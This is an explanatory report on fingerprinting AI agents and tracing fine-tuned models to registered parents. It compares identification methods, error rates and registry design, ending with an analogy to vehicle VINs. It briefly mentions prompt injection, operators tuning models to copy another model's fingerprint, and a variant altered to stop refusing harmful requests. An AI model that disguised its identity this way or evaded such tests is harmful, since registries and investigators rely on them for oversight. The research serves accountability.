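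LLMmap converts each question and each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. A small neural network combines the eight question-and-answer pairs into a signature of 384 numbers, and LLMmap looks for the most similar signature in its database. Adding a new model only requires storing its signature.

A version of LLMmap that chose from a fixed list of 42 models identified the correct one 95.3% of the time. The test used *system prompts* (the standing instructions a deployer gives a model) that were not in its training data. Accuracy was lowest for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%, partly because LLMmap confused that model with a fine-tuned version of it.

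LLMmap did worse in later tests. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) disguised 12 models with 18 system prompts, many of them long and taken from real services, and tested how well each method could pick out the model from 27 candidates. LLMmap was right only 36.6% of the time when its stored answers came from one general prompt. Many commercial services also refuse questions outside their subject, and an off-topic filter rejected 133 of LLMmap's 144 attempts.

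AdaptPrint avoids the filter by asking a question that suits the service, such as a shopping question for a shopping assistant. It then gives part of the reply to each candidate model and checks which model's continuation is most like the rest of the original reply. It was right 80.6% of the time with three opening questions and 56% to 66% of the time with one. The tester has to be able to run every candidate, so the method can't identify private models such as the research prototype in the Hugging Face attack.

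Testers can also watch an agent at work. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes LIDAR, a test that identifies the model behind a coding agent. LIDAR gives the agent three small programming jobs, each in two versions. In one version, the first run of the software's tests fails for a temporary reason, and LIDAR records whether the agent tries again at once or looks for a cause. It turns the six runs into 272 measurements and compares them with earlier runs of known models. Among 24 recent models, LIDAR picked the right one 91.4% to 98.9% of the time, depending on the framework. LLMmap was right 45% to 57% of the time on the same models.

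In these tests the framework ran on the tester's own computer, and only the model was hidden. LIDAR therefore suits a company that wants to check whether its supplier has swapped in a cheaper model, which a valid signature would not reveal. It would help the hotel in Lisbon little, because the hotel cannot give a visiting agent programming tasks. The hotel could put test questions on its website, but a well-protected agent should ignore unexpected instructions on a web page because they look just like prompt injection.

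### Writing style

An agent's writing style can be analysed without its cooperation, as long as there is enough text. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a classifier on many answers to the same prompts to recognise which model had written each one. It distinguished five chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with 97.1% accuracy. Among four sizes of one model, Qwen-2.5, accuracy fell to 59.8%, where guessing would give 25%. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) cites a classifier that told five models apart by the program code they wrote, with 95.4% accuracy.

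The newest models can recognise which developer's model wrote a text without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave them single stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For the other eight developers, accuracy was at most 35%. It usually mistook Kimi K3 for Claude and Qwen3.8 models for GPT, perhaps because their developers had trained them on those models' output. This is awkward for a register because style is least reliable for identifying open-weight models, where there may be no outside deployer to ask for records.

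Detecting that software wrote a text is much easier than identifying which agent wrote it. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. So the hotel could be fairly sure that an agent had written a complaint without knowing whose agent it was.

Writing style can also reveal the principal. Claude Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year. If Maria posts that often and her agent forwards a complaint in her own words, a pseudonymous identifier may not hide her.

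An order for shoes contains too few words for any of this, so style is mainly useful for emails, forum posts and code.

### Browsing and network traffic

A website can observe how an agent connects and what it does on the page. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a site that recorded the timing of requests, the settings of the encrypted connection, the headers sent with each request, and mouse and keyboard activity. Six web agents visited it 30 times each, as did 30 people. The researchers trained a classifier on 29 of each agent's visits, tested whether it could recognise the agent from the remaining visit, and repeated this until they had tested every visit.

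Mouse and keyboard activity identified every visitor correctly. Timing was right 85.7% of the time, headers 82% and connection settings 76.7%. The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had almost identical connections and differed mainly in how they used the page. Browser Use, an open-source framework, gave itself away by sending combinations of headers that no real browser would produce. A website that wants to block an agent has to decide sooner, however. After three requests, the classifier's F1 score was only a little above 0.6. (F1 combines the share of matches that are correct with the share of wanted visits found, and 1 is perfect.)

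*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) reports a larger experiment with seven browsing agents. Each made 1,000 visits to book a flight, shop or post in a forum, and 56 students did the same tasks. Classifying visitors by their behaviour on the page gave an F1 score of 0.999, compared with about 0.8 using details of the browser and computer. The agents' pointers jumped straight to each button, while people's moved across the screen. ChatGPT Agent pasted text with the Windows shortcut even when it reported that it was on a Mac.

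The same researchers turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, which fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, so it probably recognised Manus because the agent identifies itself.

A network operator, such as an employer, can analyse traffic without decrypting it. AgentPrint, the method in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), sends prompts to known agents, records the metadata that encryption leaves visible, and trains a neural network to recognise each agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which reviews this research, gives AgentPrint's F1 score as 0.866. It also cites another study that identified models with 97.7% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each model. An employer could use such methods to find agents missing from its inventory. The hotel could not use AgentPrint,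 which needs the traffic between the agent and its user.

| Signal | Who can collect it | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to test questions | Anyone the agent will answer | Model, often the exact version |
| Conduct on test tasks | Someone who controls the framework | Model version |
| Writing style | Anyone who has enough text | Developer, sometimes the model |
| Browsing behaviour | The website | Framework, or a company's agent product |
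| Encrypted traffic | The network operator | Agent product or model |

None of these signals identifies Maria's agent among the other customers' copies of the same product.

### Copies with the same instructions

A deployer's system prompt might narrow the search further. In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 288,000 responses from four model families and attributed 24.4% of the variation in output to the choice of prompt. They also tested whether a suspected copy of a prompt produces answers closer to the original's than an unrelated prompt does. They measured the test's success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen answer from the copy scores higher than one from the unrelated prompt, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.876 when both prompts ran on the same model and averaged 0.725 across different models.

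The unrelated prompts covered the same broad subject but set a different task, such as diagnosis instead of checking drug interactions. Two rival AI travel agents with similar instructions would probably be harder to tell apart. Even a perfect test would show only that an agent follows deployer B's instructions, and all eight of B's helpers may follow them.

Better measurements would not separate identical copies. Suppose the hotel has observed some behaviour *E* and wants to know whether helper 1 or helper 2 produced it:

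odds after seeing *E* = odds before × P(*E* | helper 1) / P(*E* | helper 2)

If both helpers have the same model, instructions, tools, hosting and inputs, each is equally likely to produce *E*. The fraction is then 1, and the odds don't change, however much text the hotel collects. The helpers' answers may differ because models choose words partly at random, but those differences can't help the hotel tell the helpers apart.

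Some copies of a model can be told apart if they are hosted differently. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, found that the software and hardware that run a model cause tiny differences in its calculations, which can show up in its text. They could reliably identify these components from the outputs. This method might therefore distinguish copies of one model at deployers A and B, but it would not distinguish eight copies on the same system at B.

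A helper's history can also distinguish it from the others. If only one helper knew Maria's travel dates, a message that mentions them probably came from that helper. Making this inference requires B's logs. B could also build a different secret pattern of choices, a *watermark*, into each helper, but a deployer willing to do that could sign the requests instead.

### New instructions, tasks and models

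A small change can be enough to defeat a stored fingerprint.

| Change | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence asking for a formal tone | Chen and colleagues' prompt test, on a task with short answers | AUC 0.978 | AUC 0.547 |
| System prompt that hides the model's identity | LIDAR, with six models in one framework | 97.2% correct | 91.7% correct |
| Task that the classifier had not seen | FP-Agent, behaviour only | F1 0.999 | F1 0.63 to 0.80 |
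| Model left out of training but added to the database | LLMmap | 91% correct | 81% correct |

LIDAR's small loss suggests that working habits are harder to disguise than names or tone, but the change in that test was meant to hide the model's name, not to alter how it worked. A user can change an agent's browsing habits just by asking. In FP-Agent, Anthropic's browser agent normally filled in text fields in one step, but it typed letter by letter when told to.

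Adding details of the browser and computer kept FP-Agent's score on new tasks between 0.93 and 0.97. However, most of those details reflected the machines used for the test, so they would be less helpful if thousands of customers ran the same agent on their own computers.

Unrecorded models are a bigger problem, because a program that must choose from a list will always pick a model on it. LIDAR can return "unknown", and Wang, Xie and colleagues tested this with 16 models on its list and four others. It correctly identified 71% to 76% of the runs by listed models, but wrongly attributed 12% to 15% of the runs by unlisted models to listed ones. Their version of LLMmap did so for at least 90% of the unlisted runs. Altered models are also hard to identify. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), LLMmap ranked the correct parent first for only 5 of 22 models derived from known ones.

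None of these experiments systematically compared an agent before and after an update. LLMmap can distinguish two releases of Microsoft's Phi-3 that differ mainly in how much text they can take in at once. A method that sensitive may fail to recognise an agent after its deployer installs a new version, but one that ignores such differences will confuse more agents with one another. Changes to safety rules or to the randomness of answers can also disturb a fingerprint, according to *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026).

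### How many matches are wrong?

Accuracy figures can mislead when the wanted agent is rare. Suppose a booking platform has 1,000,000 sessions in a month, and 10,000 of them belong to an agent that it wants to ban. A test catches 95% of that agent's sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- True matches: 95% of 10,000 = 9,500
- False matches: 1% of 990,000 = 9,900
- Share of matches that are right: 9,500 / (9,500 + 9,900) = 49%

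If the platform blocked every match, most of the sessions it blocked would not be the wanted agent's. If that agent had only 100 sessions, there would be 95 true matches and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one match in a hundred would be correct.

For 95% of the matches to be right in the first case, the platform would need to cut the false matches from 9,900 to 500, an error rate of about 0.05%. Small experiments cannot demonstrate a rate that low. Kang and colleagues' perfect score means that, for each agent, none of the 180 visits by other agents and people was mistaken for one of its own. By a standard rule of thumb, zero errors in *n* independent trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3/*n*, which is 1.7% for 180 trials.

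A second test helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. With the same error rates, it would keep 9,025 of the 9,500 true matches and only 99 of the 9,900 false ones, so 99% of the remaining matches would be right.

A smaller share of the matches is right if other customers use copies of the wanted agent. Suppose that 50,000 of the innocent sessions come from such copies. The test flags 95% of these as well, or 47,500, plus 1% of the other 940,000 innocent sessions, or 9,400. Only 14% of the matches are then right. A second behavioural test would not remove the copies, because it would flag them as often as it flags the wanted agent.

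### Using and renewing a stored fingerprint

The booking platform could reasonably use a match to decide which sessions to examine, or ask for a signed identifier before accepting a large order. It should not ban a customer or name a suspect on a match alone. To connect a session to Maria's agent, the platform would also need something specific to that agent, such as an account, a payment or a record in the deployer's logs. In the Hugging Face case, a fingerprint might have pointed to OpenAI's models sooner, but investigators would still have needed the credentials and the hostname to establish who was running them.

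In the first example, a failure to match is more informative. Of the 980,600 sessions that the test does not flag, only 500, or about one in 2,000, belong to the wanted agent. A failure to match is therefore good evidence that a session is not the wanted agent's if that agent has not changed, but weak evidence if its operator expected the test and altered its instructions.

Operators may also imitate somebody else's agent. Wang, Xie and colleagues cite research in which a provider could tune a weaker model to copy another model's fingerprint. A court should therefore hear how the fingerprint was made, how often the test is wrong on agents that were not used to develop it, and how many copies of the agent were in use.

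If deployer B's register entry lists model Y for an agent, but the agent repeatedly behaves like another model, the registry has grounds to ask B for an explanation. B may have changed the model without updating the entry, or a new system prompt may have made the test give a wrong result.

A registry should renew an agent's fingerprint whenever the deployer changes the model, framework, system prompt or hosting. It also needs scheduled checks, because a supplier can change a model without telling the deployer. A monthly check seems a sensible starting point, but this is a guess, because none of these experiments measured how long a fingerprint lasts. If accuracy fell between checks, the registry could check more often.

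Renewing a fingerprint takes some work. LIDAR's references required 90 runs for each combination of model and framework, although 54 runs gave nearly the same accuracy. All copies of the same version can share one reference, so Maria's twenty helpers would not need twenty sets of tests. The registry should keep replaced fingerprints, with their dates and the settings used, just as it should keep old public keys.

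## Can a copied or fine-tuned model be traced to a registered one?

Suppose the registry lists the open-weight model Y with its developer and safety tests. Anyone can download Y, train it further on hotel bookings and run an agent on the result, which may have no entry of its own. An investigator who can trace the altered model's *lineage*, the set of models it came from, back to Y can look up Y's known faults and warn people who use other models from the same family.

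*SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts one model as derived from another if it inherits a substantial share of the other's weights. Under this definition, a model that merely behaves like another is not derived from it.

### Hashes and declared parents

A registry can recognise an exact copy of a registered model by its hash, a short code computed from the file of weights. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a code of 64 letters and digits from a file of any size. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 code, so a file whose hash matches the one in the registry is almost certainly the registered model.

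The hash stops matching as soon as anyone changes the weights, even slightly. Fine-tuning changes them, and so does *quantisation*, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. If three weights in Y are 0.1372, −0.0618 and 0.2951, a copy that rounds to the nearest 0.05 stores 0.15, −0.05 and 0.30. The copy will usually answer much as Y does, but its hash will look nothing like Y's. Saving the same weights in another file format also changes the hash. A registry could avoid this by hashing the weights in a fixed order instead of the file, but that would not help once someone had rounded them.

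A hash mismatch is therefore almost no evidence that a model is unrelated to Y. The hotel in Lisbon also never sees the weights of deployer B's model, so it would have to trust whatever hash B reported.

Model-sharing platforms also let publishers declare a model's parents. On Hugging Face, a publisher can name the base model and state whether the new model is a fine-tuned, merged or compressed version of it. For well-known models, other public evidence often supports these links. *Beyond QA Matching* looked for evidence of 22 parent-child links and found some for all of them, but graded it as strong for only 15. Because the paper did not record the revision or a hash of each model downloaded, a later team cannot be sure of testing the same files.

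A publisher's declaration of a model's parent is a good starting point, but a registry needs a way to check it because some publishers have a reason to hide the parent model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) gives the example of a start-up that fine-tunes another company's model and claims to have trained it from scratch, which lets it escape the licence. Shao and colleagues cite a real case in which a student group at Stanford reportedly plagiarised the model MiniCPM.

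### Comparing weights

Measuring the distance between two models' weights can give the wrong answer about whether one is derived from the other. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) reports distances from Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta. Vicuna, a fine-tuned descendant, was at a distance of 4. Llemma, a descendant with much more extra training, was at 189, further away than the unrelated model Amber, at 145.

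HuRef, a method by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *HuRef*, compares the direction of the weights instead. If a model's weights form one long list of numbers, that list points in some direction in a space with billions of dimensions. According to the abstract of *HuRef*, this direction hardly changes once the first long phase of training has settled. The comparison uses *cosine similarity*:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

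Here a and b are the two lists. The top of the fraction is the sum of each number in a multiplied by its counterpart in b. Dividing by the lengths of a and b as vectors means that only their directions affect the score. Lists with the same direction score 1, and unrelated lists usually score close to 0.

Two models can store the same weights in a different order and still behave identically. HuRef therefore compares combinations of weights that do not depend on the order. In a very simplified example, one part of a model holds the weights 2 and 3, and the part that works with it holds 5 and 7. Together they produce 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 31, and the sum is still 31 if both parts swap the order of their weights.

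According to the 2025 survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, HuRef can turn these combinations into an image and verify it with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which proves a statement without revealing the data behind it. A company with a closed model could then deposit a fingerprint with a registry and keep its weights secret.

### Comparing internal activity

REEF, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, compares what happens inside two models as they process the same text:

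1. The tester gives both models the same 200 questions and records the numbers that one layer of each model produces.
2. For each model, the tester calculates how similar these numbers are for every pair of questions. The result is a table with 200 rows and 200 columns.
3. The tester measures how well the two tables agree.

The tables have the same size even if one model is much smaller than the other, so REEF can compare a model with a cut-down version of itself. The last step uses a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA):

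CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) × HSIC(Y, Y))

X and Y are the two tables of recorded numbers, and HSIC measures how strongly they vary together. The denominator scales the result so that a perfect match scores 1.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Llama 2 7B, heavy fine-tuning affected REEF's similarity score less than HuRef's cosine score. Llemma, a model derived from Llama 2 7B by training on another 700 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), still scored 0.996 on REEF but only 0.226 on HuRef. Unrelated models averaged 0.236 on REEF.

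Later work casts doubt on that last figure. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, computed CKA for two unrelated sets of random numbers. With 200 samples and 8,192 numbers per sample, the score was 0.976. A corrected formula reduced it to 0.001, but unrelated models still scored high on REEF. Among 14 models from seven families, unrelated pairs averaged 0.718 with the original formula and 0.646 with the corrected one. One small Qwen model scored higher with an unrelated model than with its own fine-tuned version. Tang and colleagues think that models trained on similar data for similar tasks come to represent text similarly. The two papers used different models, which may explain part of the gap between 0.236 and 0.718.

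FuseLLM-7B learned from three models, and REEF scored its similarity to them at 0.9996 for Llama 2, 0.671 for OpenLlama and 0.62 for MPT. The two lower scores are well within the range that Tang and colleagues found for unrelated models, though Zhang and colleagues count all three as successful identifications. In a similar test of another combined model, FuseChat-7B, REEF's three scores match its scores for three cut-down versions of Llama in the same table to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

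Tang and colleagues propose fingerprinting a model by tracking how strongly each layer changes the numbers passing through it. They report that this method reliably separates related from unrelated models. Each fingerprint is less than 0.3 megabytes, so storing one for every registered model would take little space.

### Marks implanted before release

A developer can also prepare for later copying by teaching the model a secret response. In instructional fingerprinting, the developer of Y chooses ten strings of near-random characters as secret keys and trains Y to answer each with the same unlikely word. The researchers used the Japanese word for hedgehog. To test a suspect, the developer enters the keys and calculates the success rate:

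success rate = keys that produce the secret word / keys tried

An unrelated model is very unlikely to answer gibberish with "hedgehog", so several such replies are strong evidence that a model descends from the registered one. Implanting this response in a model with 13 billion weights took less than a minute on one graphics processor.

Some versions of the mark survive fine-tuning better than others. The researchers marked 11 models and fine-tuned them on ordinary datasets. In the strongest version, all ten keys worked every time, but this test needs part of the suspect model's weights and a private add-on kept by the developer. In a version that needs only the suspect model's answers, 32% to 44% of the keys still worked in ten of the models, and 78% in the other. More natural wording raised the rate to 100% in 11 of 12 further tests and to 75% in the other. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports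 that its implanted marks still worked after quantisation and that most of the marked models kept them after fine-tuning.

Implanted marks cannot help with models already released without them. They also require the developer's cooperation years later, when it may have closed or may prefer not to know. Each test reveals a key to whoever runs the suspect model, so the developer needs a stock of unused keys. A dishonest developer might also claim somebody else's model. A registry could make this harder by storing a dated hash of the keys before release, to prove that the developer did not invent them afterwards.

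A fine-tuner can add a mark of its own, so one model may carry marks from several companies in its history.

### Comparing answers

Nikolić and colleagues need neither weights nor secret keys. They give two models the same random openings of text and count how often both continue with the same token:

μ = openings with the same next token / all openings

Unrelated models also agree on many words, so μ alone is weak evidence of ancestry. The tester therefore also measures how often the suspect agrees with *control models*, comparable models known not to be its ancestors.

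Suppose the tester tries 3,000 openings, and the suspect agrees with Y on 1,500 (50%) and with the closest control on 1,050 (35%). If the suspect's true rate of agreement were the same for both, chance would typically produce a gap of about 1.3 percentage points, so a 15-point gap is very unlikely to be luck. The method reports Y as the parent only if Y beats every control by a statistically significant margin. It applies a stricter standard when there are more controls, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm from random sampling at 5%.

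That 5% does not include errors caused by badly chosen controls. Two medical models from different companies may agree often because both specialize in medicine, and general-purpose controls would make this agreement look like descent. In a varied set of 531 models, fewer than 10% of the reported parents were correct when the test used four randomly chosen controls, compared with at least 90% when it used all 57 available controls. With more questions, the test found more of the true descendants but also made more mistakes, because it began to pick up weaker similarities unrelated to ancestry.

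*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) traces a model to its original by looking for inherited mistakes, much as scholars work out which manuscript a scribe copied from inherited variations, including errors. The method uses multiple-choice questions to which the original model consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely gives. In one example with 40 such questions, a fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B gave the original's answer 39 times, and an unrelated model did so ten times. With 40 randomly chosen questions, the fine-tuned version matched the original 32 times and the unrelated model 21 times.

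*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a related test, LLMPrint. It uses specially written prompts to find which of two words a base model is more likely to output, then checks whether the suspect model favors the same words.

The tests differ in what they require:

| Test | From the suspect | From the registered model |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | File of weights | Stored hash |
| HuRef | Weights | Weights, or a fingerprint made from them |
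| REEF | Weights, to observe internal activity | Weights, or stored activity on the same questions |
| Implanted mark | Answers; the strongest version also needs some weights | The developer's secret keys |
| Model provenance testing | Answers | Answers, plus answers from control models |
| Stemma | Answers | The model's scores for possible answers |

A registry or an auditor could run the tests in the last two rows without help from Y's developer, since Y has open weights.

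### Survival after changes

The most systematic comparison is LeaFBench, which Shao and colleagues built from seven base models and their descendants. It contains 149 model versions, and each method had to decide for 1,937 pairs whether one model derived from the other. The table gives the AUC for each type of change (0.5 is no better than guessing). The last column shows how many derived models each method found when allowed to wrongly match 1% of the unrelated pairs.

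| Method | Fine-tuning | Merging | Quantisation | Distillation | Found at 1% false matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF (weights) | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 99.2% |
| HuRef (weights) | 0.984 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 94.3% |
| REEF (internal activity) | 0.843 | 0.936 | 0.851 | 0.843 | 63.4% |
| MET (answers) | 0.505 | 0.568 | 0.589 | 0.561 | 35.6% |
| LLMmap (answers) | 0.535 | 0.579 | 0.551 | 0.515 | 25.3% |
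| TRAP (answers) | 0.619 | 0.670 | 0.743 | 0.567 | 22.7% |

PDF compares how widely certain weights vary from layer to layer. MET checks whether two models' answers follow the same statistical pattern. TRAP uses prompts designed to get a particular answer from one specific model.

If a registry can get the suspect model's weights, it should compare them directly with the registered model's. This takes less than a minute for a small group of models, while TRAP took about three hours. HuRef did much better here than in REEF's own tests, probably because few models have had as much extra training as Llemma. Even a low HuRef score can be informative if unrelated models score lower still. REEF gives high scores to descendants, but also to many unrelated models.

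*Distillation* trains a "student" model to imitate the answers of a "teacher". LeaFBench defines descent by inherited weights, so its distillation column shows whether a method can find the model that the student started from. HuRef's perfect scores in that column therefore do not mean that it can identify the teacher. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for example, began as a Qwen model and learned from the answers of DeepSeek-R1. A comparison of weights should identify the Qwen model, but DeepSeek-R1 would appear in the record only if the publisher declared it. A student that starts from random weights has no parent by this definition, even if it has copied the teacher's behavior and faults.

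Newer tests that use answers have reported much better results than those in LeaFBench:

| Test | Set of models | Derived models found | Wrong matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provenance testing (2025) | Over 600 models, mostly fine-tuned | 80–90% | 5–10% of reported parents |
| LLMPrint (2025), after further training | Descendants of five base models | 87–96% | 0–1.5% of unrelated models |
| LLMPrint (2025), after quantisation | Same five base models | 81–98% | 0–1.2% of unrelated models |
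| Stemma (2026) | 770 pairs with fine-tuning, merging and other changes | 87.8% | 1% of unrelated pairs |
| *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) | 22 models with 19 possible parents | Correct parent ranked first for all 22 | Not applicable to a ranking |

Each method's designers also chose its test, so these figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The method in *Beyond QA Matching* needs the suspect model's probabilities for four possible answers, which many commercial services do not provide. Still, Stemma's result is much better than the 23% to 36% that answer-based methods achieved in LeaFBench. Neither Stemma nor model provenance testing accounts for an operator who tries to defeat the test.

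False matches also add up when a registry searches for an unknown parent. With a false-match rate of 1%, a search through 1,000 unrelated base models will return about ten false parents along with the true one. Checking a single parent that the publisher has declared or an investigator already suspects is much safer. Nikolić and colleagues found that nearly all matches were correct when the tester named the candidate in advance. A registry could use a model's answers to draw up a shortlist, then ask the deployer for the weights to determine the true parent.

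### A base model and three descendants

Suppose the developer of Y implants ten secret keys and releases the weights. One firm fine-tunes Y on travel data to make Y-Travel, and another fine-tunes it on program code to make Y-Code. A third publisher averages the weights of these two to make Y-Mix. The tests would put roughly the following in the register:

| Evidence | Y-Travel | Y-Code | Y-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
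| Declared parent | Y | Y | Y-Travel and Y-Code, if the publisher names both |
| Hash | New | New | New |
| Comparison of weights with Y | Strong match | Strong match | Strong match |
| Y's secret keys | Most or all should work | Most or all should work | Uncertain after merging |
| Comparison of answers | Y | Y | Perhaps no single parent |

Every test that works would place Y-Mix in the right family, but most could not reliably show where in the family it belongs. For example, one weight is 0.40 in Y, 0.44 in Y-Travel, 0.38 in Y-Code and 0.41 in Y-Mix, so on that weight Y-Mix is closer to Y than to either of its parents. Over all the weights, if the two rounds of fine-tuning changed Y by equal amounts in unrelated directions, Y-Mix would be equally far from all three models, and the distances alone would not show that it is a merger.

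The comparison of answers has a similar problem. Suppose Y-Mix agrees with Y-Travel on 62% of openings, with Y-Code on 61%, and with no control on more than 35%. If the tester asks only about Y-Travel, the test will confirm it as a parent. If the tester enters both as candidates, the multi-candidate version of the test can name only one parent, and it requires the best match to beat every other candidate by a statistically significant margin. A gap of one percentage point over 3,000 openings is too small, so the test would report no parent.

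*Beyond QA Matching* found a milder version of this difficulty. Its method separated parents from models of other families perfectly (an AUC of 1), but did less well at separating parents from other members of the same family (an AUC of 0.897).

An investigator with the weights of all three models can do better by averaging Y-Travel and Y-Code and comparing the result with Y-Mix. If nearly every weight matches, Y-Mix is almost certainly a merger of the two. This works only if she already suspects the right two parents, which is a good reason to require publishers to declare them.

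HuRef and REEF also cannot show which of two related models came first, because they give the same score in both directions. The registry's dates can help. If the registry recorded Y's hash in March and Y-Travel's in June, Y must have existed by March. Y-Travel might still be older than its registration, but its publisher would have to provide evidence.

### When a changed model needs a new entry

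Under Chan and colleagues' rules, a fine-tuned system gets a new identifier that links to the old one. Using a similarity score to exempt small changes from this rule would be risky, because lineage tests measure what stays the same and can miss the change that matters most.

*SELF* (2025) measures the distance between features of two models' weights, where zero means no difference. The ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-7B was 0.6330 from the base model, and so was a version whose name indicates that it was altered to stop refusing harmful requests. An unrelated model, Mistral 7B, was more than 34 away. The score correctly places both versions in the Qwen family, but a registry that relied on it would treat them as interchangeable.

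A new hash is a better trigger, with different consequences for different changes:

| Change | What the register should do |
|---|---|
| Exact copy on another website | Keep the entry and add the new location |
| Same weights in another file format | Keep the entry and add the new hash |
| Quantisation | Add a version under the same entry, with its own hash and test results |
| Fine-tuning or removal of parts of the model | Create an entry with a link to the parent |
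| Merging | Create an entry with links to all parents |
| Distillation | Create an entry with separate links to the starting model and the teacher |

Quantisation, which compresses a model by rounding its weights, is the hardest case. The compressed model usually behaves much like the original, and popular models may have dozens of compressed versions, so separate entries would clutter the register. But rounding can change some answers, so a safety test of the full model does not prove the compressed one is safe. If someone else made the compressed version, the register should also name them, because the original developer cannot correct their file.

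The registry should record whether each parent link comes from the publisher's declaration or from a test, and which test. Readers can then tell whether "derived from Y" in a given entry means a near-perfect match of weights or an unverified claim.

### Why ancestry does not identify the operator

Suppose police link a scam agent with certainty to the model Y-Travel, which has been downloaded 40,000 times. Anyone who downloaded it, or got a copy from someone who did, could be running the agent. The website that hosts it might have records of which accounts downloaded the file, but not of what each person did with it.

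Nikolić and colleagues mention reports that somebody had used Llama 3.1 for military operations, in breach of its licence. Anyone could look up who developed Llama, but that alone does not show who was using it.

Tracing an agent to a closed model narrows the search much further, because few people outside the company that developed the model could have its weights. The agent might still belong to one of the company's customers or to someone who stole the weights.

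When a model's weights are open, the developer of the base model is usually the easiest party to find, and it may know about faults shared by all the models derived from it. But investigators still need a signed permission, a payment record or the host's records to reach someone who can switch the agent off.

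## How do vehicle registers handle repair, rebuilding and cloning?

Over twenty years, a car may have four owners, a new engine and a rebuilt front end, and a thief may copy its number onto another car. Vehicle registers handle this by splitting a car's identity into parts. The table shows the usual arrangement in the United States.

| Part | Who issues or keeps it | When it changes | What it is for | Nearest equivalent for an agent |
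|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle identification number (VIN) | Manufacturer | Almost never | Telling one vehicle from all others | Permanent identifier |
| Licence plate | State | After a theft, a move to another state or, in many states, a sale | Letting witnesses and cameras identify the vehicle | Signing key or credential that the registry can withdraw |
| Title | State | At each sale | Recording who owns the vehicle | Record of the deployer and principal |
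| History | Police, insurers, scrapyards and manufacturers | After a theft, write-off or recall | Warning buyers and officials | Incident and test records |

A single number could not serve as both VIN and plate. If someone copies a plate, the state can cancel it and issue another without losing the car's history, which is filed under the VIN. If the VIN were also the plate number, cancelling it would separate the car from its record. A VIN is also too small for a witness to read from across the street. A sale changes the title but not the VIN, even in the many states where the seller keeps the plates and the buyer needs different ones.

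The same split would suit agents, because Deployer B could replace a stolen signing key without losing the agent's record of incidents. But an agent's credential, unlike a plate bolted to a car, is visible only if the agent's software sends it.

### The 17 characters of a VIN

The US rule on VINs includes a worked example, 1G4AH59H45G118341, which breaks down as follows.

| Position | Characters | Meaning |
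|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1G4 | Manufacturer and type of vehicle |
| 4–8 | AH59H | Features such as the body and engine |
| 9 | 4 | Check digit |
| 10 | 5 | Model year (2005) |
| 11 | G | Assembly plant |
| 12–17 | 118341 | Production number |

The check digit comes from the other 16 characters:

1. Turn each letter into a number. Here A is 1, G is 7 and H is 8. Digits keep their own value.
2. Multiply the 17 values by the weights 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 10, 0, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. The check digit's own weight is 0, so it does not affect the result.
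3. Add the products: 8 + 49 + 24 + 5 + 32 + 15 + 18 + 80 + 0 + 45 + 56 + 7 + 6 + 40 + 12 + 12 + 2 = 411.
4. Divide by 11. Since 37 × 11 = 407, the remainder is 4, which is also the answer in J. J. Keller's *Content requirements*, a copy of the rule. A remainder of 10 becomes the letter X.

Suppose a clerk swaps two digits near the end and types 118431. The sum becomes 412 and the remainder 5, so the computer rejects the number. Some errors still get through because several letters share a value, such as A and J, which both count as 1.

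A VIN's check digit can't detect cloning, because a thief who copies all 17 characters copies the digit too. Anyone can also calculate a valid digit for an invented VIN. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines the digit only as a way to verify accurate transcription. An agent's identifier could include a check digit to catch errors when a person reads it out to a help desk or types it into a court form, but the digit would not replace a signature.

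The VIN also includes a car's plant and model year, which helps a manufacturer identify every vehicle from one plant and year. This works because those details never change. The model an agent runs on may change within a week, so the agent's identifier should not describe the agent, just as an LEI does not describe the company it identifies.

### Two cars with one number

In VIN cloning, a thief takes the number of a legally owned car and puts it on a stolen one, usually of the same model. Claims Journal (2016) cites an estimate by the National Crime Prevention Council that cloning had led to more than $36 million in fraudulent sales since 2001. The estimate is old and can include only discovered clones.

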